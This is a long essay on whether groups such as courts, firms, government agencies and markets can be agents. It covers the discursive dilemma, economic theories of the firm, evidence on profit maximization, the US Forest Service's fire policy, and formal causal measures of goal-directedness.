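A court that decides by vote can contradict itself even if every judge reasons perfectly and votes independently. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups with a way of resolving such contradictions, including firms and governments, can have beliefs and goals of their own. Many economists reply that a firm is only an arrangement among people, and that any goals belong to those people.

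### What a group agent needs

List and Pettit published the fullest version of their theory, *Group Agency*, in 2011. *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they first work out what any agent needs and then argue that some groups have it. An agent needs representational states (such as beliefs), motivational states (such as desires) and the capacity to act on both. List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can meet these conditions.

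The conditions are functional: a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does. A bakery's sales forecast works like a belief if it changes when sales change and the bakers use it to decide how much dough to make. An accurate forecast that nobody uses isn't one of the bakery's beliefs. The account doesn't require the bakery to be conscious, so Velasquez would reject it.

Beliefs can guide action only if they fit together, and groups find this harder than individuals do.

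### Three judges who contradict themselves

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and his behaviour would breach a contract of that kind (*q*).

| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p and q*: liable |
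|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court decides all three questions by majority, it finds that the defendant broke a valid contract and also that he isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on *p* and *q* and letting the verdict follow, in which case the defendant is liable, or by voting only on the verdict, in which case he is not liable.

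The US Supreme Court faced this choice in 1991, when it reviewed the murder conviction of Oreste Fulminante. He was entitled to a new trial if his confession had been coerced and its use in court had not been harmless. Five of the nine justices thought the confession was coerced, and five thought its use was not harmless, but only four thought both. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought there had been no coercion, but he accepted the majority's finding that there had, to give the lower court a clear instruction. Fulminante therefore got a new trial, although most of the justices' own views did not support one.

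### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, she accepts either it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). They then look for a procedure that turns the members' judgments into group judgments with the same three properties. The procedure must also meet three conditions:

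- Universal domain: it works for any combination of judgments that the members could rationally hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: it treats all propositions alike, so if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

No such procedure exists for a group of two or more members that must judge *p*, *q*, "*p and q*" and the negation of "*p and q*".

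The case of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both *p* and *q*", so the court must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*". But that implies *p*, which the court has rejected.

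This extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge in each pair accepting both *p* and *q* and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to all three propositions, so the numbers stay equal. With an even number, half the judges might accept "*p and q*" while the other half reject it. The court must then accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither. A two-thirds rule, or any other rule that only counts supporters, has the same problem.

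### How groups get around it

Real groups avoid the problem by giving something up. Sometimes the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question, and the group is as consistent as she is. But a group can't count on its members' opinions lining up this way, so relying on it means giving up universal domain.

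A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. Suppose it has $k$ questions to settle and accepts an answer only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support it. With three questions, more than two-thirds must support each accepted answer, so fewer than a third dissent from it. At least one member therefore agrees with all the accepted answers, which are consistent as long as her own views are. The group gives up completeness, much as the pizza committee's vetoes left some toppings unranked. List and Pettit warn that a group requiring such wide agreement would usually get nothing done.

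Many companies give up anonymity, the requirement that every member's views count equally. List and Pettit think directors have implicit authority to keep the company consistent regardless of its members' views, although shareholders can revolt.

The option most important to their theory is to vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, which gives up systematicity. In another of their examples, three employees own a company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. One employee doubts that the guard would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Each premise still has majority support, so a company that votes on the premises will buy the guard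 against the judgment of every member.

The members may disagree about which questions are the premises, and the order in which the questions come up often settles this. Suppose a political party has three members, who agree that cutting taxes and spending more on defence would together require cuts elsewhere. One member supports all three policies, another supports only the tax cut, and the third supports only the defence spending. If the party votes on taxes in January and defence in June, it will have committed itself to cuts that two of its three members oppose. If it votes on the cuts after taxes but before defence, it will reject them and then have to reject the defence spending too. The party is path-dependent in the same way as the pepper markets, except that the hidden part of its state is a record of past votes.

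### Is the group's view anyone's view?

List and Pettit conclude that a group's beliefs are not simply its members' beliefs added up. Knowing only what the employees thought about forgoing the pay rise would not be enough to work out what the company would do. That would require knowing what they thought about the premises and how the company made decisions. The company's view still depends entirely on its members and their rules, but its view on a given question does not depend only on the members' views on that question. List and Pettit take this to show that the company is an agent in its own right. Kennedy's vote is a good example, because he reasoned from what the court had found and not from what he believed.

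The theorem doesn't establish this much, however, because it is about judgments, and an agent must also want things and act. A short computer program could work out a consistent verdict from the judges' votes on *p* and *q*, but that would not make the program and the judges an agent. The argument is stronger for a company that has to deal with the consequences of its decisions, since it must notice when a new plan conflicts with an old commitment and revise one of them.

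Other philosophers think they can explain all this with individual intentions. Michael Bratman argues that when two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it and that they do so through plans that fit together, and both know this. Kirk Ludwig extends this kind of analysis to institutions. On his account, when a company signs a contract, one person signs, and her signature counts because the members have accepted an arrangement that gives her this role. The employees who bought the guard against their own judgment are not a counterexample, since each could have intended to abide by the vote.

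Much of this dispute is about how to count agents rather than what anyone will do, but it becomes a dispute about facts when the people change. If a company's goals are only those of its executives, they should change when new executives arrive, whereas goals that also depend on rules, records and routines should partly survive. Thomas Hobbes described groups in roughly the first way, as bodies that have authorized someone to speak and act for them. Pettit objects that talk of a group agent would be redundant on this account, since one could say the same things about the person in charge.

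A firm's behavior seems to depend on both its managers and the firm itself. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved between large American firms and reported in 2003 that the managers took some of their habits with them, including how readily they borrowed and bought other companies. But some differences between firms lasted even when the managers changed.

### The firm as a bundle of contracts

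Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, deny that a firm has goals. They call it a legal fiction, meaning that the law treats it as an individual, and a "nexus" where the contracts of workers, lenders, suppliers and customers meet. These people want different things, and the firm's behavior is the outcome of a complicated balance among them. Jensen and Meckling point out that few people would attribute motives to the wheat market, and they think it's just as wrong to attribute motives to a firm. They apply the same description to universities, hospitals, cities, the Post Office and the US federal government.

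Their theory makes predictions about conflicts between owners and managers. Suppose a manager owns 10% of a firm. A dollar of the firm's money spent on a grander office costs her only 10 cents, so she is tempted to spend it if the improvement is worth more than 10 cents to her. The owners can pay to monitor her, and she can pay for guarantees of her good behaviour, but some loss will usually remain. Jensen and Meckling call the total of these three amounts agency costs:

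$$\text{agency costs} = \text{monitoring} + \text{guarantees} + \text{remaining loss}$$

So they expect the firm to be worth less than it would be if the manager owned all of it. They also expect managers to hire independent auditors, and lenders to restrict what firms may do, even where no law requires either.

These predictions are sensible, and they count against thinking of a firm as a single mind with a single purpose, but they don't show that the firm isn't an agent. An ant colony's choice of nest also results from many individual acts, yet the ants look unified. Jensen and Meckling themselves describe each contract as running between some person and the firm, and such contracts stay in force after everyone who negotiated them has left. Gindis (2009) complains that their approach either denies that the firm exists or reduces it to its parts. Simon objected, more practically, that explanations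 based on contracts and self-interest leave out authority, coordination and employees' identification with the organization.

Jensen and Meckling also write that, on their view, it makes "little or no sense" to separate what is inside a firm from what is outside it. If they are right, a firm fails Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality, as the tin market does. The pricing habits of shops suggest they are wrong.

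### Constraints, coalitions and garbage cans

Management researchers have long assumed that organizations have definite goals, according to the review *Organizational goals*. Simon argued in 1964 that looking for a single goal is usually a mistake, because a decision in an organization has to satisfy several requirements and calling one of them "the goal" is often arbitrary. He compared this to planning a diet. One can look for the cheapest meals that provide enough nutrition, or for the most nutritious meals that fit a budget. Cost is the goal in the first case and a constraint in the second, but both may lead to the same meals.

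Unstated requirements matter as much as stated ones. *Ends and Means in Planning*, by the political scientist Edward Banfield, mentions a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. He achieved his goal but lost something he had taken for granted. A firm has accountants, lawyers and safety inspectors partly to stop the sales department from pursuing sales in ways that would ruin the firm's finances, break the law or injure people.

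TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* explains that producers in theories of this kind treat profit as a constraint. Once the firm makes enough, other aims take priority. Simon called this "satisficing" and offered it as an alternative to maximizing (*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, 2019). We would therefore expect a firm that is making enough to overlook ways of making more, and a firm in trouble to find some of them quickly.

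Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon's ideas at Carnegie, put more weight on conflict than he did. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their statement that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". In their 1963 book, a firm is a coalition whose members never fully settle their differences. Managers hold it together with side payments, which are often promises about policy. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and also changes what the school is trying to do.

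A coalition can also put off a conflict by attending to its goals one at a time. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe a firm that is under pressure to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers, and deals with production first and the customers later. Its goals are then inconsistent over time, although each decision makes sense on its own. Cyert and March also expected departments to slant the information they pass on, and their colleagues to allow for the slant. So an organization can seem less rational than its members, whereas Simon had mostly asked how it manages to be more rational than they are.

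Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen went further in 1972 with the garbage-can model, which they developed for organizations such as universities, where goals are vague and people drift in and out of meetings. In this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a decision arrive more or less independently. Each occasion is a can into which people throw the problems and solutions they have with them. For example, a professor who has wanted a new computer for years will propose it as the answer to whatever problem the committee is discussing.

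In their computer simulation, groups often made decisions before any problem was attached to them, or after the problems had moved elsewhere. Under most conditions, solving the problem was not the most common outcome. Such an organization would probably decide differently if two meetings swapped dates. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts pointed out in 2001 that the simulation is more orderly than its description, because the simulated people tend to move together from decision to decision.

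If every decision in an organization came about this way, the organization would fail List and Pettit's conditions, because it wouldn't be acting on its beliefs and goals. It is less clear that Cyert and March's coalition fails them. A promise that a dean has to keep works much like a motivational state of the school, even if it was first made to win someone's support.

In 1952, Edward Mason doubted that the newer picture of the firm was much better for economic analysis than the old one of a single entrepreneur, and Simon quoted him in his 1978 Nobel lecture. If firms behave like maximizers, their internal politics may not matter much to outsiders.

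### Do firms maximize profit?

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow published some of the best evidence in 2019, using prices from American grocery, drugstore and general retail chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although the stores faced different competition and some had customers who were much more sensitive to price. A chain could have earned more by charging less in those stores and more elsewhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain was giving up about \$16 million of profit a year.

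A simple example shows why such losses can be modest. Suppose a chain buys a product for \$2 and sells it in two towns. At price $p$, it sells $120 - 10p$ units a day in the richer town and $100 - 10p$ in the poorer one. The best prices are \$7 and \$6, which earn a total of \$410 a day. The best single price is \$6.50, which earns \$405. The chain loses only about 1% of its profit by ignoring an obvious difference between its customers, because profit changes slowly near its maximum. Still, \$16 million is enough to hire many pricing analysts.

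The explanations for uniform prices that DellaVigna and Gentzkow heard most often from people in the industry were inertia among managers and concern for the brand's image. Other explanations fit better with profit maximization. It is hard to estimate how customers of a single store will respond to a price, and customers may resent paying more than people in the next town. Uniform prices can also reduce competition. In one estimated model of the digital camera market, two leading chains would earn more with national prices if they could commit to them, while a discount chain would earn more by varying its prices by area. Estimates of the profit lost to uniform pricing could therefore be too high if they leave out rivals' reactions.

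Differences between chains fitted the theory better. Chains with less price-sensitive customers charged more on average, roughly as a maximizer would. So a chain seems to respond to its customers as a whole and disregard who shops at which store. Simon's account would lead one to expect this kind of simple policy that works well enough. The policy also suggests that the chain is a real unit. During the Great Recession, shops' prices in one county responded to falling house prices in distant counties where the same chains had stores. An independent shop across the street has no such connection. Contrary to what Jensen and Meckling suggest, one can't predict these prices without knowing which stores belong to the firm.

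Firms also miss large gains from simple changes. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues sent consultants to large textile firms near Mumbai. The consultants spent five months helping 14 plants introduce practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule, while six other plants received only a month of diagnosis. Productivity in the first group rose by 17% within a year, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profit rose by more than \$300,000 per plant. Many owners had never heard of the practices or had assumed that they wouldn't raise profits.

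One can always defend the claim that these firms were maximizing by adding "given what they knew." That may be true of the Indian owners, but it makes the claim less useful, since an outsider would have to find out what the owners knew before predicting what they would do.

### Does competition do the maximizing?

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian offered a way to predict what firms do without assuming that anyone in them maximizes profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Eventually all the travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight. Similarly, firms that happen to do something profitable survive, and the rest close. An economist who knows which practices are profitable can predict what the surviving firms will look like.

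Alchian's argument resembles the experiment with random bidders, because in both cases the surroundings produce results that an observer might credit to the participants. If competition made firms look like perfect maximizers, their behaviour would therefore be only weak evidence that they had goals.

But competition isn't that thorough. Alchian himself said that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones. Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* makes the same point against consultants who promise optimal solutions. A firm can waste a lot and survive if its rivals waste as much. The textile firms near Mumbai survived partly because tariffs kept foreign competitors out. Well-run firms there didn't grow at the expense of badly run ones either, because owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family manage a plant. The number of men in the owner's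 family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes the more basic objection that competition and failure don't produce evolution unless the successful pass on what made them successful. The equation for selection between and within insect colonies likewise assumed that offspring resemble their parents. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage lasts through the hundreds of generations it needs to spread. Firms occasionally spin off other firms, but much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth would be left after four generations.

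Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but compares this to our seeing more long-lived stars than short-lived ones. Long-lived stars don't cause later stars to live longer, so nobody expects a star to contain elaborate machinery for prolonging its life. By his measure of optimization, if half the firms in an industry fail, survival provides at most one bit of selection, whereas specifying a complicated feature of a company takes hundreds of bits. He concludes that people design such features, and that the market only removes some of the results.

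One commenter replied that firms don't need offspring, because other firms copy a good idea. Alchian had likewise treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Another commenter was unconvinced, noting that few American manufacturers had adopted the statistician W. Edwards Deming's quality-control methods after decades of effort. The Indian experiment supports this doubt, since the practices the consultants brought had long been standard elsewhere.

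A firm can easily copy a rival's prices or shop layout, but it can't see how the rival trains its supervisors, and even the rival may not know which of its own habits matter. According to *the selfish machine*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree that depends partly on how accurately traits are copied. By that standard, competition among firms is a marginal case of natural selection. It may push firms towards simple, visible and profitable practices, but there is little reason to expect it to turn a whole firm into a profit maximizer.

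### A bureaucracy that fought every fire

Most government offices have no profits to maximize and little risk of going under. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 were still there in 1973. So if an office has a stable goal, competition probably isn't the reason.

The US Forest Service had a goal of its own for more than forty years. In 1935, after several bad fire seasons, its leaders ruled that crews should control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. The Service kept this policy until 1978, long after the people who adopted it had left. To carry it out, the Service built lookout towers and roads, bought aircraft, trained firefighters, and sent more crews when one failed.

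Kaufman had studied five of the Service's ranger districts in the 1950s to learn why rangers who worked far from any supervisor did what headquarters wanted. They had a detailed manual and kept daily diaries of their work, which inspectors checked. The Service also moved rangers often so that they wouldn't grow too attached to local people. But Kaufman thought much of the conformity was voluntary. The Service recruited people already inclined to its way of thinking, and after some years they wanted to do what it needed. This is what Simon meant by identification, and it would be hard to explain with a theory based on contracts alone.

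The Forest Service seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It had an official belief that fire was harmful, an official goal, and a large organization that acted on both. It was slow to revise the belief, but an individual with a fixed idea might have done no better. Foresters in the South showed that some pine forests need fire, and in 1943 the Service began to allow deliberate burning there. The general policy lasted another 35 years, while dead wood built up in forests that would otherwise have burned lightly.

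Funding is another explanation for why the policy lasted so long. Under a 1908 law, Congress covered the cost of emergency firefighting afterward, so the Service saved nothing by letting a fire burn. Congress ended this arrangement in the 1970s, at about the time the policy changed. Jensen and Meckling would say that the change in incentives explains the change in policy, without any need for a collective mind. But while the funding explains why the Service could afford to fight every fire, it doesn't explain why rangers in remote districts, who would not have kept any savings, carried out the policy so faithfully.

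### A firm, a ministry and a market compared

The theories divide over firms and ministries far more than over markets:

| | Retail chain | Forest Service | Tin market |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | Agent, if its plans follow from its forecasts and targets | Agent, though slow to revise its beliefs | Not an agent |
| Jensen and Meckling | Balance of private interests | Balance of private interests | Balance of private interests |
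| Simon | Several constraints, one of them profit | Several constraints, some set by law | No organization to have constraints |
| Profit maximizer | Roughly, with clear lapses | Does not apply | Not as a whole |

The main doubt about a ministry is whether its goals are its own. Congress wrote the laws under which the Forest Service worked and could have ordered it to let fires burn. Barandiaran and colleagues would liken the Service to a thermostat, which fails only by its owner's standard. List and Pettit don't require an agent to be the source of its goals, so they can call the Service an agent even if Congress chose everything it pursued. The same doubt applies to a subsidiary company but not to a family firm.

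It is less obvious why a market should fail List and Pettit's test. The tin market has nothing that works like a desire, although its prices work somewhat like beliefs. They change when tin becomes scarce, and people act on them. They are even fairly consistent with one another, since traders like the outsider who bought from Bob and sold to Ann make money by removing inconsistencies. But a retail chain whose sales fall short of its target will look for ways to close the gap, and when a forest fire escaped one crew, another came out. When the price of tin doubles, the traders each adjust their own plans, but the market has no target price or output, and no one has the job of returning it to one.

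## Can collective agency be measured?

To apply List and Pettit's theory, we have to find things in a group that work like beliefs and desires. Dennett's approach doesn't require this. He proposed that a system is an agent if we can predict it well by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as an agent. We work out what the system should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. With the physical stance, we instead predict a system from its composition and the laws of physics.

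We can take either stance towards anything, so the more useful stance is the one that predicts better for less effort. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a Go-playing program like AlphaGo, a mechanical description of the neural network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

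By this standard, we can rightly say that a company wants something if saying so helps us predict what the company will do. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn that idea into a measurement.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A device follows a rule that links what it has just met to what it does next. An agent has a goal and mostly acts in the best way to reach it. If the two kinds of explanation start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

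$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

where $M_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_{\text{device}}$ is the same average over all the rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device reacted to the square ahead and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. The odds also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because even an inefficient route to a distant place is unlikely to be an accident. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device.

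An ant mill would presumably be classified the same way, unless the list of goals included circling. Giving longer descriptions lower starting odds discourages people from inventing a goal to fit whatever happened. In one version that Orseau and colleagues discuss, a description that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly. To find out that this was luck, we have to ask what the rock would have done if the pipe had been wider.

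### What if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size however wide the pipe was, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

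The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can head left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and on the left otherwise. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, heading left becomes the better choice. The mouse passes the test if it learns about the change and switches to heading left.

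The same method can distinguish goals from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers pass together. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, which for an ant colony is natural selection.

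The method proposed by Kenton and colleagues has trouble with groups because it assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent. If a person and a robot share a goal, the method treats them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. It could likewise treat all the ants that benefit from a good nest as one agent, without checking whether they act together.

### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

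MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They choose a possible goal and model a decision-maker that acts as randomly as possible for a given level of success at that goal. They set that level so that the model predicts the system's actual behaviour as well as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

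Suppose another mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

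Success at an easy task scores lower than success at a hard one. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff. The best strategy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares. By the same reasoning, high efficiency in Gode and Sunder's auction is poor evidence that anyone was aiming for it, since even random bidders achieved it.

The score can't always distinguish goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards those variables as towards the target. For example, if a firm's decisions affect profit only through its sales and costs, the firm will seem at least as directed towards sales and costs as towards profit. To find out which is its goal, one would have to break the connection between them,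 as with the mouse's position and the cheese.

### From many agents to one

These methods were designed for single systems. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond extend them to groups, starting with what they call a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each variable has a mechanism that determines how it depends on its causes. For example, the mechanism behind the mouse's position includes how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism behind its decision is its policy.

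A decision-maker counts as an agent with a particular utility function if its policy is a rational response to every setting of the other mechanisms. "Rational" usually means that no other policy would give the decision-maker a higher expected utility, though the framework allows other standards.

To exclude trivial agents, such as a rock that supposedly values all outcomes equally, Jørgensen and colleagues require that the policy change between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, but an office that rearranged its filing system for no reason whenever tax rates changed would still pass if its utility function rated all outcomes equally. The definition therefore also has to rule out such utility functions.

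The next step is causal abstraction. Suppose we have a detailed model of all the members and a simple model in which the group is one agent. We need a translation $\tau$ from detailed outcomes $V$ to simple outcomes $V^*$, and another translation $\omega$ from interventions on the members to interventions on the group. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

$$P(\tau(V) \mid \text{do}(y)) = P(V^* \mid \text{do}(\omega(y)))$$

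for every intervention $y$ that the translation covers. In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the members and then summarize the result, or summarize the intervention first and apply it to the simple model. If the single agent in a valid simple model isn't trivial, the members form a collective agent.

This can fail, as it does for the pepper markets. If a model records only total holdings, no single agent in it can match both markets' responses. Kirman describes the same kind of failure when he complains that a representative agent may respond to a new policy differently from the real market.

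Sharing a goal isn't enough to form a collective agent. Suppose two people each choose 0 or 1. Each gets \$2 if both choose 1, \$1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. They can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both, so it isn't a valid model of the pair. It would be valid if each person assumed that the other would adapt to her choice. Depositors in a bank run are stuck in a similar way.

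### An agent made of an actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply their framework to actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic tries only to make accurate predictions. Neither part is directly trying to get the reward, but the system as a whole seems to be.

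Suppose the critic learns that one action brings a reward 26% of the time and another 66% of the time, so the actor chooses the second. If the environment changes and the chances become 74% and 34%, the critic revises its ratings and the actor switches to the first. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximizing agent correctly predicts the system's response to any such change. Kenton and colleagues had suggested a model like this but hadn't shown why it was legitimate.

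The single-agent model can represent changes to the environment but not interference with the critic. If someone made the critic overrate a bad action, the actor would choose it. A firm could have the same weakness if its sales staff only wanted good ratings from an analyst and the analyst only wanted accurate forecasts. The firm would normally look like a profit maximizer, but bribing the analyst could lead the staff to make unprofitable choices.

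### When no collective agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a group can't be a non-trivial agent. They assume that the simple model is a valid abstraction and that every intervention in it corresponds to at least one intervention on the members. They then add two conditions:

- The members' policies are fixed, so they don't change when other mechanisms do.
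- The simple model keeps all the situations that the group responds to separate, without lumping any together.

The proof compares any two settings of the simple model. Each corresponds to an intervention in the detailed model, and the members respond to any given situation in the same way under both. Since the simple model doesn't lump situations together, the group's policy is also the same under both, whereas a non-trivial agent's policy has to change between some settings.

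A hypothetical insurance office shows why the second condition is necessary. The office approves all claims under \$1,000 and rejects the rest. If the share of small claims falls from 80% to 30%, so does the approval rate. Someone who didn't know the size of the claims might think the office had become stricter, even though its rule hadn't changed.

Gode and Sunder's random bidders had fixed policies, and so did the auction. The theorem therefore implies that they couldn't form a non-trivial agent in any model that meets its conditions, however efficient their market was. The same is true of simulated ants that follow a threshold rule with fixed thresholds. The theorem doesn't apply to people or to ants that learn, because their policies can change. They may form a collective agent, but the theorem doesn't specify when.

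### Countries that vote on pollution

The framework's most detailed test is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility function

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}q_c - b_{ci}q_c^2 - d_{ci}Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q$ is the world total. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes the benefit level off, and the third is the harm from global pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues lowered the citizens' values of $a$ by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then asked whether a model with five agents, one for each country, could predict the results.

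They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it chooses the median of the levels citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, it chooses the level that one randomly selected citizen wants.

| Voting rule | Improvement | Baseline error | Model's error |
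|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Each error is the distance between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries and averaged over 500 tests that the model hadn't seen during training. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would have occurred if preferences hadn't changed. A 95% improvement means that the model's error was 95% smaller than the baseline's, and it doesn't measure the degree to which the countries were agents.

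The result for the first rule was almost guaranteed. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form that the model assumes for countries, so each country does maximize such a function. The remaining 5% of the error comes from estimating the model, not from a failure of the countries to act as agents.

The result for random dictators partly reflects chance. Suppose half a country's citizens want 1 unit of pollution and half want 3. Even someone who knew all their preferences couldn't predict the outcome with an average error below 1 unit. A person who made decisions by tossing a coin would also do badly on this test. The formal definition requires a model to get the probabilities of outcomes right, not to predict each outcome.

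The median result depends heavily on the assumed form of utility. The model gives each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, with $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ in place of $a$, $b$ and $d$. Its best choice is then

$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}$$

Jørgensen and colleagues estimated $\delta_c$ first and assumed that changes in preferences affected only $\alpha_c$. This assumption holds under the first voting rule but may not hold under the others. They then trained a neural network to set all five values of $\alpha_c$ from the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences. But setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$ reproduces any five pollution levels exactly. A low error therefore shows that a network can learn how pollution depends on citizens' preferences, but it doesn't by itself show that the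 countries are rational agents.

A stricter test would require each country's $\alpha_c$ to depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how the country responds when only foreigners' preferences change, and it could easily be wrong.

### Tests for a market, a firm and a colony

A market's most plausible goal is to maximize the total gains from trade. To test whether a market pursues this goal, one could make each trade harm a bystander. In Tubaro's example, the best three trades bring gains of 9, 5 and 1, for a total of 15. Suppose each trade also costs a bystander 6. A market that maximized total gains would make only the first trade, for a net gain of 3. Traders who ignore the bystanders would make all three, for a net loss of 3. In 1983 the economist Charles Plott reported that traders in laboratory markets largely ignored such costs.

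That is evidence against only one goal. Another test is to move wealth between traders and see whether the market still responds to outside offers in the same way. The pepper markets wouldn't, but some real markets might. Nobody knows how many real markets behave enough like a single maximizer, over a wide enough range of interventions, to count as agents.

One test for a retail chain would be to change how sensitive its customers are to prices and see whether its prices change. The evidence on uniform pricing suggests that most chains would respond to a change among their customers as a whole, but much less to a change in one town. This makes the chain more plausible as an agent than its individual stores. To find out whether the chain's goal is profit or sales, its owners could guarantee its profit for a year whatever it sold. If the managers went on chasing sales, sales would be at least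 partly a goal in their own right. The owners would also have to repeat the test with new managers, to check that the goal didn't just belong to the previous ones. A model of the firm as a single agent could pass these tests even if no employee shared the firm's view, as can happen in the discursive dilemma.

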